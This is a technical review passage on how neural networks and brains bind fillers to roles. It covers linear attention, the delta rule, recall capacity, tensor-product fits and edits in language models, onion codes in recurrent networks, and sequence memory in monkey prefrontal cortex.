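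| y | 0.6 red + blue | 0.33 red + 0.49 blue + 0.18 green | 0.02 red + 0.98 blue |
| z | green | 0.21 red + 0.21 blue + 0.58 green | green |

The running sum in linear attention returns a mixture for x and y, and the exact value for z. Separate storage alone doesn't prevent mixtures, since softmax attention with short queries blends all three colours. But softmax weights depend on the differences between scores, which grow with the length of the query, so a trained network can make the lookup as sharp as necessary by using longer queries. In linear attention, a query ten times as long only scales the mixture, to 10 red + 6 blue.

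Linear attention could still get x exactly by using the unbinding vector [1, −0.75, 0] as the query. Queries and keys come from different matrices, so a network might learn such a vector. But as in any tensor product, exact unbinding depends on the other keys in use, and with keys of 64 numbers it works for at most 64 pairs. Softmax attention has no comparable limit, because if all keys have the same length and no two are identical, each key matches itself best however many there are.

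### The delta rule

Suppose the program later sets x to green. This adds green ⊗ x to the running sum, so a query for x now returns red + 0.6 blue + green, with nothing to mark green as the current value.

Schlag and colleagues replaced plain addition with the delta rule, an error-correcting rule from 1960. Before writing, the layer reads out what S currently returns for the key, and it then writes only the difference:

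S_new = S + β(v − S k) kᵀ

The layer computes the write strength β, between 0 and 1, from the current token. *Muir* (2026) describes the update as one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the new value and what S returns for the key.

In the example, S returns red + 0.6 blue for x. With β = 1, the layer adds (green − red − 0.6 blue) ⊗ x, and S becomes [[0, 0, 0], [0, 0.8, 0], [1, 0, 1]]. A query for x now returns exactly green. Because the keys overlap, the correction also corrupts the result for y, which changes from blue + 0.6 red to 0.64 blue + 0.6 green. The delta rule guarantees the newest binding but distorts older ones with similar keys.

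Schlag and colleagues tested the rule on sequences of 40 random pairs with only 20 different keys, so many keys received a new value partway through. The plain sum failed, and the delta rule did best of the methods they compared. The delta rule also helped on Wikipedia articles, where a small model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) of 38.3 with the plain sum and 35.5 with the delta rule, compared with 34.1 for a standard transformer. In a larger model that carried S over from one stretch of text to the next, perplexity rose above 260 with the plain sum but was 29.4 with the delta rule.

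Many later models also have a forget gate, which shrinks S a little before each write so that old bindings fade. Gated DeltaNet combines such a gate with the delta rule, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) lets the network control erasing and writing separately.

### How many pairs a fixed state recalls

Associative recall is the standard test of these memories. The model reads a list of random key-value pairs, followed by one or more of the keys, and has to return the matching values.

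Schlag and colleagues gave their layers 64-dimensional keys. Plain linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, as expected when 64 dimensions allow at most 64 independent keys. Standard attention did far better, although its training didn't fully converge above 500 pairs. The test was strict because the layer had to return almost exactly the right vector. A fixed-size state can hold more pairs if the right value only has to outscore the others.

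Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, used that looser standard and found that the number of pairs recalled is roughly the number of entries in the state divided by 32, so a model with a 1,024-entry state recalls about 32 pairs. The number of parameters and the division of the state into heads mattered much less. Accuracy fell smoothly as they added pairs, which is consistent with growing interference.

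From this they predicted that a single layer from one of their language models, with about 130,000 numbers in its state by their ratio, could recall around 3,600 pairs. After training on 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens, a layer with the delta rule (DeltaNet) recalled 3,442 and plain linear attention 3,018. The capacity formula for random vectors gives about 94% for a memory of this size, so the trained layers came reasonably close but didn't exceed it.

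*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports a less favorable result for much smaller loads. It gives the smallest state dimension at which a gated linear attention model reached 90% accuracy. The size of the full state is this dimension times a fixed width.

| Source | Fixed-state model | Pairs | State | Recall | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlag and colleagues | plain sum | about 60 | 64-dimensional keys | errors begin | few errors up to about 500 pairs |
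| *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* | gated sum | 8 | dimension 8 | 90% | at least 99.9% |
| the same | gated sum | 16 | dimension 32 | 90% | at least 99.9% |
| the same | gated sum | 24 | dimension 64 | 90% | at least 99.9% |
| Lindqvist and Orvieto | plain sum | 4,096 | about 130,000 numbers | 73.7% | not compared |
| the same | delta rule | 4,096 | about 130,000 numbers | 84.0% | not compared |

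The dimensions in the middle rows are medians of five training runs, and results varied fourfold between runs. Tripling the number of pairs took eight times the state, much more than interference would require. Plain linear attention also failed at 16 and 24 pairs, though it was among the best models in Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests. Differences in training probably explain much of this. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that gated models learn recall slowly and approach the others only after long training.

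### Looking inside the state

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) examined a trained network in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* to find out how a state holds information. Mamba belongs to a related family of models with a fixed-size state. Without its gates and nonlinear parts, it becomes linear attention preceded by a short convolution. In a text such as "A 6 B 3", the convolution gives the layer each token together with the one before it, so the layer can form the product of A and 6. The simplified model failed completely without the convolution.

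The trained state looks like random numbers. Koren and colleagues multiplied it on both sides by matrices computed from the model's weights, which turned it back into a table with one row for each possible value and one column for each possible key. The large entries were in the cells for the pairs in the text. The state was therefore a compressed sum of value-key products, as the theory requires.

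They also derived a formula for recall whose main term is the square root of the number of state entries per pair, which is also the signal-to-noise ratio in a random superposed code. They proved that every model with a fixed-size state is subject to the scaling that follows from this ratio, whether it stores sums of products or something else.

Outer products are built into this network's architecture, so finding them is less surprising than it would be in a network that had to learn multiplication. The network learned to use the right tokens as keys and values, and to give different keys nearly orthogonal vectors.

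### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained language models with 340 million parameters on ordinary web text. They then gave each model a passage and the beginning of a copy, and measured how well it predicted the rest of the copy. Each model saw the correct preceding words at every step. For passages of 2,048 tokens, the standard transformer was 95.4% accurate and DeltaNet was 56% accurate. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did hardly better than the roughly 50% it scored without the original passage.

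After some training on copying, the same DeltaNet reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens with a state of the same size, so it had previously lacked training rather than capacity. In the sample of web text, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare word pair that had already occurred in the same context, so a model can predict most text fairly well without precise recall. The standard transformer learned to copy perfectly up to 4,096 tokens but fell to 3% at 8,192, beyond the lengths in its training. Even when tokens are stored separately, the network can retrieve the right one only if it can match the query to the right slot.

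In the copying tests, models that used the delta rule also recalled recent bindings better than earlier ones. With a single layer, they copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. For plain linear attention, the ratio was 0.88.

Long texts remain difficult, even when the model needs only one item. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) tested a Gated DeltaNet with 500 million parameters on finding a single fact in unrelated text. In one version of the task, its accuracy was 100% at 2,000 tokens, 84.6% at 4,000 and 24.8% at 8,000. The model processes the text before it is clear which fact it will need, so it writes much of the surrounding text into the same state. A version that reads the state differently scored 50.8% at 8,000 tokens, which suggests that some of the errors come from reading rather than storage.

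### Hybrid models use both

Developers increasingly combine a fixed-size state with full attention because a fixed-size state can limit precise recall, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as essentially a scaled-up version of the hybrid that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) presented in *Kimi Linear*. Kimi Linear's full-attention layers store one vector of 576 numbers for every token, while its linear layers store a state whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text (*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, 2026).

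In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found that the hybrid models Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 don't rely solely on their softmax (full-attention) layers for recall. They gave each model a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango = wood", and asked for the value of one key. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer. When they cut off its later layers, its accuracy fell to chance unless they kept a particular softmax layer, which evidently retrieved the answer.

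They then copied the state of the three linear layers just before that one from a prompt that asked about a different key. The model answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases, though its own dictionary and question were unchanged. In this task, the superposed state specified which key to look up, and the separately stored tokens supplied the value. Removing those three layers left accuracy at 100% because later softmax layers compensated, but removing the corresponding layers from the smallest Qwen3.5 reduced it to 13%.

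### Do transformers as a whole compute with superposed bindings?

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes that transformers in general approximate a vector symbolic architecture. Queries and keys act as roles, values as fillers, and attention weights as a soft form of unbinding, while the residual stream superposes the results. If so, language models confuse two variables because of interference, and designers could reduce that interference by making the keys closer to orthogonal.

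For linear attention, the correspondence is exact, and S is even a full tensor product rather than a compressed one. Dhayalkar's subject is mainly standard attention, which works differently:

| Operation | Linear attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Bind | multiply the value by the key | store both at the same position |
| Combine bindings | add them into one matrix | append them to a list |
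| Unbind | multiply the matrix by the query | compare the query with every key, then average the values |

Long-context transformers accumulate keys and values without adding the pairs together. Dhayalkar nevertheless calls these stored keys and values "a growing superposed store of bound pairs". The proposal also treats attention weights as binding strengths, but the weights depend on the query and therefore describe retrieval.

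Position encoding is a closer match. Many transformers rotate pairs of numbers in each key and query by angles proportional to the token's position. Dhayalkar likens this to the permutations in vector symbolic architectures. It is even closer to binding with complex numbers, which also adds angles, though position encoding uses regular angles rather than random ones.

The claim about the residual stream is partly exact, since every layer adds its output to the stream. But an attention head adds only a mixture of values, without the keys that retrieved them. The role is still recorded if the head marks it. If one head always retrieves the subject and another the object, each multiplies what it retrieves by its own output matrix, so their sum is a linearly transformed tensor product with the heads as one-hot roles. The algebra holds for any attention layer, but the roles are meaningful only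 if the heads specialise in this way. The nonlinear layers between the attention layers have no counterpart among the standard binding operations.

Dhayalkar reports no experiments and concedes that real models depart from the scheme, because their keys overlap, heads serve several purposes and attention is often spread over many tokens. This makes the proposal hard to refute, since one can count successful reasoning as evidence of the algebra and treat failures as departures from it. Dhayalkar suggests measurements that could make it testable. One is to fit known binding operations to what a head does, though a good fit wouldn't identify the operation. A more informative one is to increase the number and similarity of the bindings and track how errors grow. Lindqvist and Orvieto's recall curves already provide half of this test for linear attention, because they vary the number of pairs.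 In a standard transformer, researchers would have to run the test on the residual stream at a single position, where several bindings may share the same units.

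## Do trained networks store sums of filler-role products?

Linear attention stores sums of products because its designers built the multiplication in. Most networks have no operation that multiplies a filler by a role, so whether they learn such codes in training has to be tested by experiment. McCoy and colleagues do this with a method they call DISCOVER. They fit an explicit tensor product to a network's internal vectors, replace the real vectors with the fitted ones, and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

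### Replacing an encoder with an equation

Take a small recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder reads the letters one at a time and ends with a single vector of 64 numbers, E. Its decoder receives only E and writes out the answer. The analysis has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on many lists and record E for each one.
2. Choose a hypothesis about the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be "first", "second" and so on.
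3. Fit the equation E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b. Gradient descent finds the filler vectors, the role vectors, the linear map W and the constant vector b that make the squared error as small as possible. The network itself doesn't change.
4. For lists that played no part in the fitting, calculate the right-hand side, give it to the decoder, and count how often the whole output is correct.

If a network stores sums of filler-role products, and the roles are positions counted from the left, then the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, has to equal the vector for V M Z. A recurrent network's architecture doesn't guarantee this, so the equation could easily fail.

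The method failed in some early tests. McCoy and colleagues introduced it under another name in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, and applied it to several networks that copied strings of digits. A network that combined the digits along a tree matched only roles based on tree positions. One that read in both directions matched none of the six role schemes they tried, though it also got only 83% of its copies right. For four sentence encoders of the time, a "bag of words", in which every word has the same role, did nearly as well as the structured schemes on most tests. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos and colleagues (2020) then had the analysis learn its own roles and used the fitted vectors to edit a network's behaviour.

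### Five hypotheses about position

For the 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues trained four types of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. (Interleaving turns Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z.) They compared five role schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of M in "Q M Z C" | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 |
| Right to left | third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | second from the left and third from the right | 21 |
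| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

Bidirectional roles worked best overall. With the fitted vectors, average accuracy over ten training runs was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% for the other. The neighbour scheme has 35 times as many roles and did worse every time, so the number of roles doesn't explain this. The bag of words did badly, as expected on tasks that depend on order. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which makes the input order irrelevant, the bag of words fitted reasonably well.

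Because a standard transformer can pass this test with one binding per vector, McCoy and colleagues also built a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can read only the vector at the first letter. That vector has to hold the whole list, and the equation still fitted. (The 97.3% comes from the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists.)

The good bidirectional fits don't prove that the networks encode position from both ends. Bidirectional roles include all the information in both one-way schemes, so they would also perfectly fit a network that encoded position only from the left. A successful fit shows that the equation contains everything the decoder needs, but the equation may also contain information the decoder doesn't need.

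### What a period stores

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, but the final period is the first token that comes after all the words, so its vector can contain information from all of them. McCoy and colleagues analysed the period's vector at five layers in each of seven models, from GPT-2-XL to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from that vector, then gave this network the fitted vectors.

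For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstructions were perfect from both real and fitted vectors. For lists of three to five nouns, accuracy with the real vectors was typically above 85%, and the bidirectional fit did about as well. For longer sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted much better than grammatical roles. This held even when the separate network had to produce a parse of the sentence, so periods seem to store word order more than grammar.

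These results show what a newly trained network can extract, which may not be what the language model itself uses. A fit can also succeed while missing much of the vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) fitted tensor products to the vectors at periods after similar sentences in three language models. The fits explained over 60% of the variance, which could leave more than a third unexplained. In small recurrent networks, the fits explained 94% on average, and the decoder was right 99.97% of the time.

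### Replacing the input vectors of GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, uses such a code. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. Starting at the first token where the prompts differed, they replaced every input token's vectors in all 25 layers with fitted vectors, so the model had to answer from those.

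The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. With its own vectors, GPT-OSS scored 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and above 96% on the other tasks.

In the best role scheme, each token's vector holds that token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would contain *the*, *spy* and *helped*. Each role combines a word's own position with the position of the token whose vector contains it, so *spy* has the role "subject noun, as stored at the verb". Schemes with only one binding per vector did worse than this one on every task, though not always by much, which suggests that GPT-OSS puts several bindings into one vector. On the Python task, a scheme with one binding per vector slightly outperformed one that included all the earlier tokens but identified them only by word order.

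### Editing one binding

Editing a single constituent is a direct test of Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that the constituents of a tensor product can't cause anything. McCoy and colleagues made such edits with a technique from Soulos and colleagues called constituent surgery. To turn Q M Z into Q M U, they subtract the fitted product for Z in third place and add the one for U:

E_new = E − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third)

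Here E is the network's real vector, and only the edit comes from the fit. The letter networks responded correctly almost every time. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, usually changing many vectors at once. To replace "spy" with "astronaut" in the sentence above, they edited every token from "spy" onwards in every layer. The average success rate was 90.3%. These are some of the edits they describe:

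| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a sum (3 becomes 8 in −2 + 3 × −4) | 97.8% |
| Replace a letter in a Python list | 99% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

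Most of these are above the average, so some of the other kinds must have done worse.

An edit that moves an adjective might only change its place in the word order. McCoy and colleagues checked this with pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, the edit moves "popular" from fifth word to eighth, but the grammatical change differs. If GPT-OSS tracked only word order, an edit made for one sentence would work on the other. For this pair, these mismatched edits never worked, while matching edits always did. The contrast was weaker for relative clauses, where mismatched edits succeeded up to 61% of the time.

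When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vector of the word in question, filler edits worked almost as well as before, but role edits did much worse. The identity of a word seems to stay mostly at its own token position, which acts as a slot, while information about structure is present at many positions. This makes sense because later layers of a transformer can retrieve a word from its own position. The traces of "spy" at later tokens help the equation fit, but GPT-OSS apparently doesn't rely on them much to identify the word.

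### The held-out-pair test

None of these results rules out atomic pair features. If every filler and every role in the equation has a one-hot vector, each pair gets its own cell, and W can assign that cell any vector. The fit is then a lookup table, which would work even if the network's pairs had no parts in common.

To rule out this possibility, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when fitting the equation. For example, they left out every list with C in third place but included lists with C elsewhere and lists with other letters in third place. The fitted equation should predict the missing pair if the network builds its vectors from shared parts, but there is no basis for that prediction if each pair is atomic.

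Even with atomic pairs, a decoder could get some answers right by elimination. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the decoder was fitted without A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. It can place M, Q and W, leaving three letters that can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a random guess would be right one time in six. With n held-out pairs, the baseline is 1/n!.

McCoy and colleagues checked the test on two artificial encoders, one that used a tensor product and one that gave every filler-role pair its own random vector. The equation fitted both encoders almost perfectly on familiar pairs, but on held-out pairs it worked only for the tensor product.

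In real networks, most results were well above the baseline:

- Among the letter networks, eleven of the twelve combinations passed, though some varied widely between runs. The standard transformer that interleaved letters did not pass.
- The period vectors passed in all seven language models, apart from the earliest layer in some cases.
- GPT-OSS passed on five of its six tasks and failed on arithmetic. In the trials McCoy and colleagues used to tune the method, arithmetic accuracy with two held-out pairs was 43%, below the 50% baseline.

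McCoy and colleagues don't explain the failure in arithmetic. One possible reason is that they withheld three of the ten digits from each place in the expression, which left only seven from which to learn what that place contributes.

The fitting procedure doesn't always find shared parts even when they exist. For three language models, accuracy with five held-out pairs was 0% until McCoy and colleagues added a penalty on unnecessary dimensions, which raised it to 86–90%, against a baseline of under 1%. The penalty can't create regularities that the vectors lack, so these results are good evidence for systematic binding. They are less informative about how much of each vector is systematic, since a network could also have atomic features for common pairs.

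### Systematic codes, unsystematic behaviour

Neural networks often fail with new combinations of words and grammatical roles. Kim and Linzen (2020) trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" occurred only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it was an object. These mistakes seem to contradict the held-out-pair results.

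This result doesn't show that the networks can represent new pairs, because McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs only from their equation. The networks themselves were trained on those pairs. McCoy and colleagues explain the difference using word2vec, a system that learns one vector for each word. Its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, and it learns the vector for "queen" from sentences that contain the word. Without such sentences, the vector would still be random, and the arithmetic would fail. In the same way, a network might learn regular vectors for all the pairs in its training data without learning a procedure that produces the right vector for a new one.

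The held-out-pair test is therefore evidence that networks reuse fillers across roles, but not that they can handle pairs absent from their training. To locate the failure, researchers could withhold a pair from the network's own training and then give the decoder the vector that the equation predicts for that pair. If the decoder answers correctly, the encoder caused the failure. If not, the decoder can't use the new combination either.

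### Hand-made roles and fixed templates

People devised the roles in these experiments. For the Python task, McCoy and colleagues wrote a scheme with 3,771 roles that specify, for instance, which list a letter belongs to and where in the code that list appears. They used the same scheme for all 25 layers, although the layers probably store different things. The winning scheme had more roles than its closest rival in five of the six tasks, but fewer in the syllogism task.

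The texts are just as controlled. The sentences come from small artificial grammars, and the held-out-pair tests mostly use one template per task. A short program could solve every task perfectly. Nobody knows what the roles would be in an ordinary paragraph, or whether a manageable number would be enough.

Like any tensor product fit, these fits aren't evidence for shared codes over slots. The edits aren't either, because subtracting one product and adding another works whether or not the roles overlap.

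### Position as magnitude

One result looks like a counterexample to the whole account. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to repeat random strings of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. They expected each position to have its own subspace slot. To test this, they searched for such subspaces and copied their contents from one string's vector into another's. They tried the same with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Finally, they tried an edit that adds or removes a symbol's pattern at a strength that depends on its position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended string:

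| Units in the network | Subspace per position | Subspace per neighbouring pair | Strength depends on position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks mark a symbol's position by how strongly they store it. Suppose a = [1, 0, 0], b = [0, 1, 0] and c = [0, 0, 1], and each symbol in a string is stored at 0.4 times the strength of the one before it. The string "b a c" becomes [0.4, 1, 0.16]. The entry for b is the largest, so b came first. Subtracting b leaves [0.4, 0, 0.16], so a is next, and subtracting 0.4 × a leaves c. This also works for repeated symbols, since "a b a" gives [1.16, 0.4, 0]. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

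The onion code suits a small network because it needs only 30 distinguishable directions, one for each symbol. Using a separate direction for each symbol in each of nine positions would require 270 in a space of only 48 or 64 dimensions. The onion code also depends on how the network decodes the vector. These networks received each symbol they produced as their next input, which let them determine what to subtract. When Csordás and colleagues removed this feedback, the networks didn't learn the onion code.

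A tensor product can describe this code. In the example, the roles are the one-element vectors [1], [0.4] and [0.16]. In the real networks, each unit has its own set of strengths, so the code multiplies fillers and roles element by element, as Gayler's scheme does. The successful edit, which subtracts the old symbol's scaled pattern and adds the new symbol's, is a form of constituent surgery.

But describing the onion as a tensor product means giving up exact unbinding, because the three role vectors are multiples of one another and no unbinding vector can return the second symbol without the first. In networks with 64 units, a linear probe recovered 1% of the strings, while a probe that removed one symbol at a time recovered 97%. The letter networks that McCoy and colleagues analysed included recurrent ones with 64 units, and it is unclear from the excellent fits whether those networks used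 subspaces, onions or something in between.

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) found a variant of the onion representation in a recurrent network that repeats English words. As in the onion representation, later phonemes (speech sounds) change the network's vector less, but the direction of the change also rotates with position. Edits based on this "spiral" worked better than edits based on magnitude alone or on separate subspaces. A tensor product can also describe the spiral, because the strength and rotation depend only on a phoneme's position, so the role vector can include them.

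Momeni and colleagues also analysed recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine people who listened to short sentences. Activity changed less from one phoneme to the next later in a word, even after they controlled for later phonemes being more predictable. This result fits both codes, but it concerns successive responses to sounds, so it doesn't show that the brain adds the phonemes of a word into one stored pattern.

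The equation covers subspaces, onions, spirals and even atomic pairs, but it excludes codes in which an item's contribution depends on the other items beyond what the role scheme records. Momeni and colleagues saw a hint of such dependence, because their edits failed more often when the result would break the sound patterns of English. The held-out-pair test excludes more codes, since it requires the pairs to share parts.

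### Approximately symbolic

These findings bear on an old dispute about whether the mind works with symbols. Eliminativists hold that neural networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind, and that symbolic descriptions are "occasionally useful but often misleading", as McClelland and colleagues put it in 2010. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave symbolically only by implementing a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues defend an intermediate position that Smolensky proposed in 1988 and that they call limitivism. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in some limit but are only approximately symbolic in practice.

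One argument against eliminativism is that the edits work because the symbolic description predicts what GPT-OSS will do. An eliminativist could reply that the tasks were symbolic to begin with, so any network that solves them has to track the same distinctions. That reply is reasonable for the fits, but it doesn't explain the results on held-out pairs, since a network could solve every one of these tasks with atomic features.

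The case against implementationalism is weaker. McCoy and colleagues argue that a true symbol system would have responded correctly to every edit, not just 90.3% of them. But some failures may come from errors in the fitted vectors or the wrong choice of roles. Even a conventional computer makes mistakes if its hardware is noisy.

Their more interesting evidence comes from the vectors for periods. For complex sentences, the reconstruction network got 71% right with real vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS and 96% with the fitted ones, although it had trained only on real vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors are noisy versions of a tensor product, and that the fit removes the noise. Part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation, because the equation takes the actual words and their positions as input and so restores any binding that the period's vector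 has lost. The result shows that the reconstruction network relies on something close to a tensor product, but not that the rest of the vector is noise.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that some of the deviations are useful, perhaps because they help a network combine strict rules with looser statistical patterns. Tasks with exact rules can't settle this. Researchers could replace a model's vectors with sums of filler-role products while it processes ordinary prose, and see whether its predictions get worse. A decline would suggest that the deviations matter, though the researchers might just have left out some of the roles.

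## Sequence memory in recurrent networks and the prefrontal cortex

To repeat a telephone number, a person has to remember which digit was in each position. The digits are fillers and their positions are roles, so the task tests binding almost in isolation. Psychologists have catalogued the mistakes people make on it, and neuroscientists have recorded from thousands of neurons in monkeys performing similar tasks.

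### A network that makes human mistakes

People recall the start of a list best, and the last item or two better than the middle. When they misplace an item, they usually put it next to its correct position. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Short-Term Memory for Serial Order*, reproduced these patterns with a recurrent network that had no built-in slots or position markers. The network received letters one at a time and learned to repeat them in order. After training, it held the whole list as one pattern over its internal units, the sum of a pattern for each letter in its position. A letter's patterns for neighbouring positions were similar.

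Such a code would lead to human-like errors because its position vectors overlap. Suppose the overlap is 0.6 between neighbouring positions, 0.36 between positions two apart, and keeps shrinking by the same factor with distance. If the network unbinds a five-letter list using the vector for position 1, it retrieves the first letter plus 0.6 of the second, 0.36 of the third and smaller amounts of the rest. This interference totals 1.31. For position 3 it totals 1.92, because there are neighbours on both sides. The strongest competitor is always a neighbouring letter, and interference is greatest in the middle of the list. Interference is equal at the two ends, so the extra advantage of the first items must have another cause, such as noise that builds up during recall.

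The network also recalled lists better when they contained letter pairs that were common in its training, as people do with familiar sequences. A simple slot would store any letter equally well. But a slot memory could show the same effect if people use their knowledge of common pairs to fill in missing letters, so this result doesn't rule out slots.

### Guesses and swaps in human visual memory

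Vision researchers have argued about slots for a long time, mostly using a task with a continuous answer. People see several coloured squares, and after a short blank interval they pick the colour of one of them from a colour wheel. Researchers then describe the spread of answers as a mixture:

p(answer) = a × (bell curve around the right colour) + b × (bell curves around the other squares' colours) + c × (flat distribution)

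The width of the curves measures how precise the memories are, b is the rate of swaps, and c is the rate of random guesses.

Zhang and Luck (2008), in *Discrete fixed-resolution representations in visual working memory*, modelled each colour report as either a noisy memory of the target square or a random guess. When the number of squares rose from three to six, guesses became much more common while precision hardly changed, as if people had about three slots and no information about the remaining squares. In *The precision of visual working memory is set by allocation of a shared resource*, Bays, Catalao and Husain (2009) added a third possibility, that people reported the colour of a different square. This explained many of the apparent guesses, and precision kept falling as the number of squares grew. They concluded that all the items share one limited resource.

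That conclusion doesn't settle how the brain binds, because a shared resource could consist of separate groups of neurons that get smaller as more items arrive. Items could then lose precision without ever mixing. The swaps are more relevant. In *Neural Architecture for Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory*, Schneegans and Bays (2017) attribute them to noise in people's memory for the feature used as the cue, such as location, which makes squares with similar locations easier to confuse. Overlapping roles would also produce this confusion. But as with Oberauer's word lists, the errors don't rule out separate slots, because the slots could have received the wrong contents.

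### A ring of places for every rank

Recordings from neurons can measure the overlap directly. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to watch two or three targets appear one after another, each at a different place on a ring of six. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, the monkeys had to look at those places in the same order. They were most accurate on the first item but, unlike people, showed no advantage for the last. When they made mistakes, they mostly swapped neighbouring items, more often late in the sequence.

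The team used calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow, to record from 33 small patches of the lateral prefrontal cortex, with 3,609 neurons in one monkey and 1,716 in the other. They estimated each neuron's response to each of the 18 combinations of six places and three ranks during the last second of the delay. Across all of the first monkey's neurons, the six response patterns for a given rank, one for each place, lay close to a plane and formed a ring, like the places on the screen. The planes for the three ranks were nearly at right angles to each other.

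A short equation captures this geometry:

E ≈ λ₁Q₁x₁ + λ₂Q₂x₂ + λ₃Q₃x₃

Here x₁ is the first place, as two coordinates on a ring that all ranks share. Q₁ turns those coordinates into a pattern in the plane for the first rank, and λ₁ is the strength of that pattern. The strength fell with rank, so later places had smaller rings. The equation matched the first monkey's data closely, with similarity scores of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98 for the three ranks. The second monkey's data had a similar geometry for sequences of two places, but the similarity was less clear for sequences of three.

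This is a tensor product with a linear map, as Xie and colleagues point out, but that form covers both slots and superposed codes. Their other measurements tell more:

- **Separate groups of neurons:** Between 32% and 38% of neurons contributed to each rank, and many contributed to more than one. Neurons for a given rank weren't clustered at any distance from about 10 to 500 micrometres. Damage to a small patch should therefore weaken all the ranks slightly, though the team didn't test this.
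- **Overlap between ranks:** A decoder trained on one rank did poorly on the others. The remaining overlap was greater for neighbouring ranks than for the first and third, and greater between the second and third than between the first and second.
- **Reuse:** Decoders for the first two ranks also worked on sequences left out of their training, and on sequences of a different length. They even worked on some error trials. If a monkey saw places 1, 3 and 6 but chose 2, 3 and 5, the code for the middle place was still readable. Not every patch passed these tests.

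The monkeys' neurons thus seem to use subspace slots that overlap a little, much like the codes for left and right gambles that Johnston and colleagues found. The same kind of overlap plays a larger role in Botvinick and Plaut's network.

The near-right angles alone are weaker evidence for purpose-built slots than they seem, because a network that assigned ranks to random directions would produce them too. By Smolensky's formula, two random directions in a space of 3,609 neurons have an expected overlap of only about 0.013, though correlations between real neurons leave fewer effective dimensions, which raises this figure. The pattern in the remaining overlap is more informative, because random assignment would give every pair of ranks the same expected overlap.

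Xie and colleagues propose that this overlap causes the swaps. Overlap and swaps both increase along the sequence, but the code also gets weaker, and a weak code is easier to misread even without overlap. On error trials, the rings nearly disappeared. The monkeys may have lost the item. But if the analysis grouped trials by the place shown, they could also have stored a different place at full strength, and averaging over several stored places would have hidden the rings. Grouping error trials by the place the monkey chose would help to distinguish these explanations.

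In an earlier model by Botvinick and Watanabe (2007), each neuron multiplies a fixed preference for an item by a preference for a rank. Some of the neurons recorded in the monkeys fit this model, but many preferred different places at different ranks. One favoured place 6 at the first rank, places 4 to 5 at the second and places 3 to 4 at the third. The product of place and rank describes the population well, but not its individual neurons.

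### Slots whose contents move

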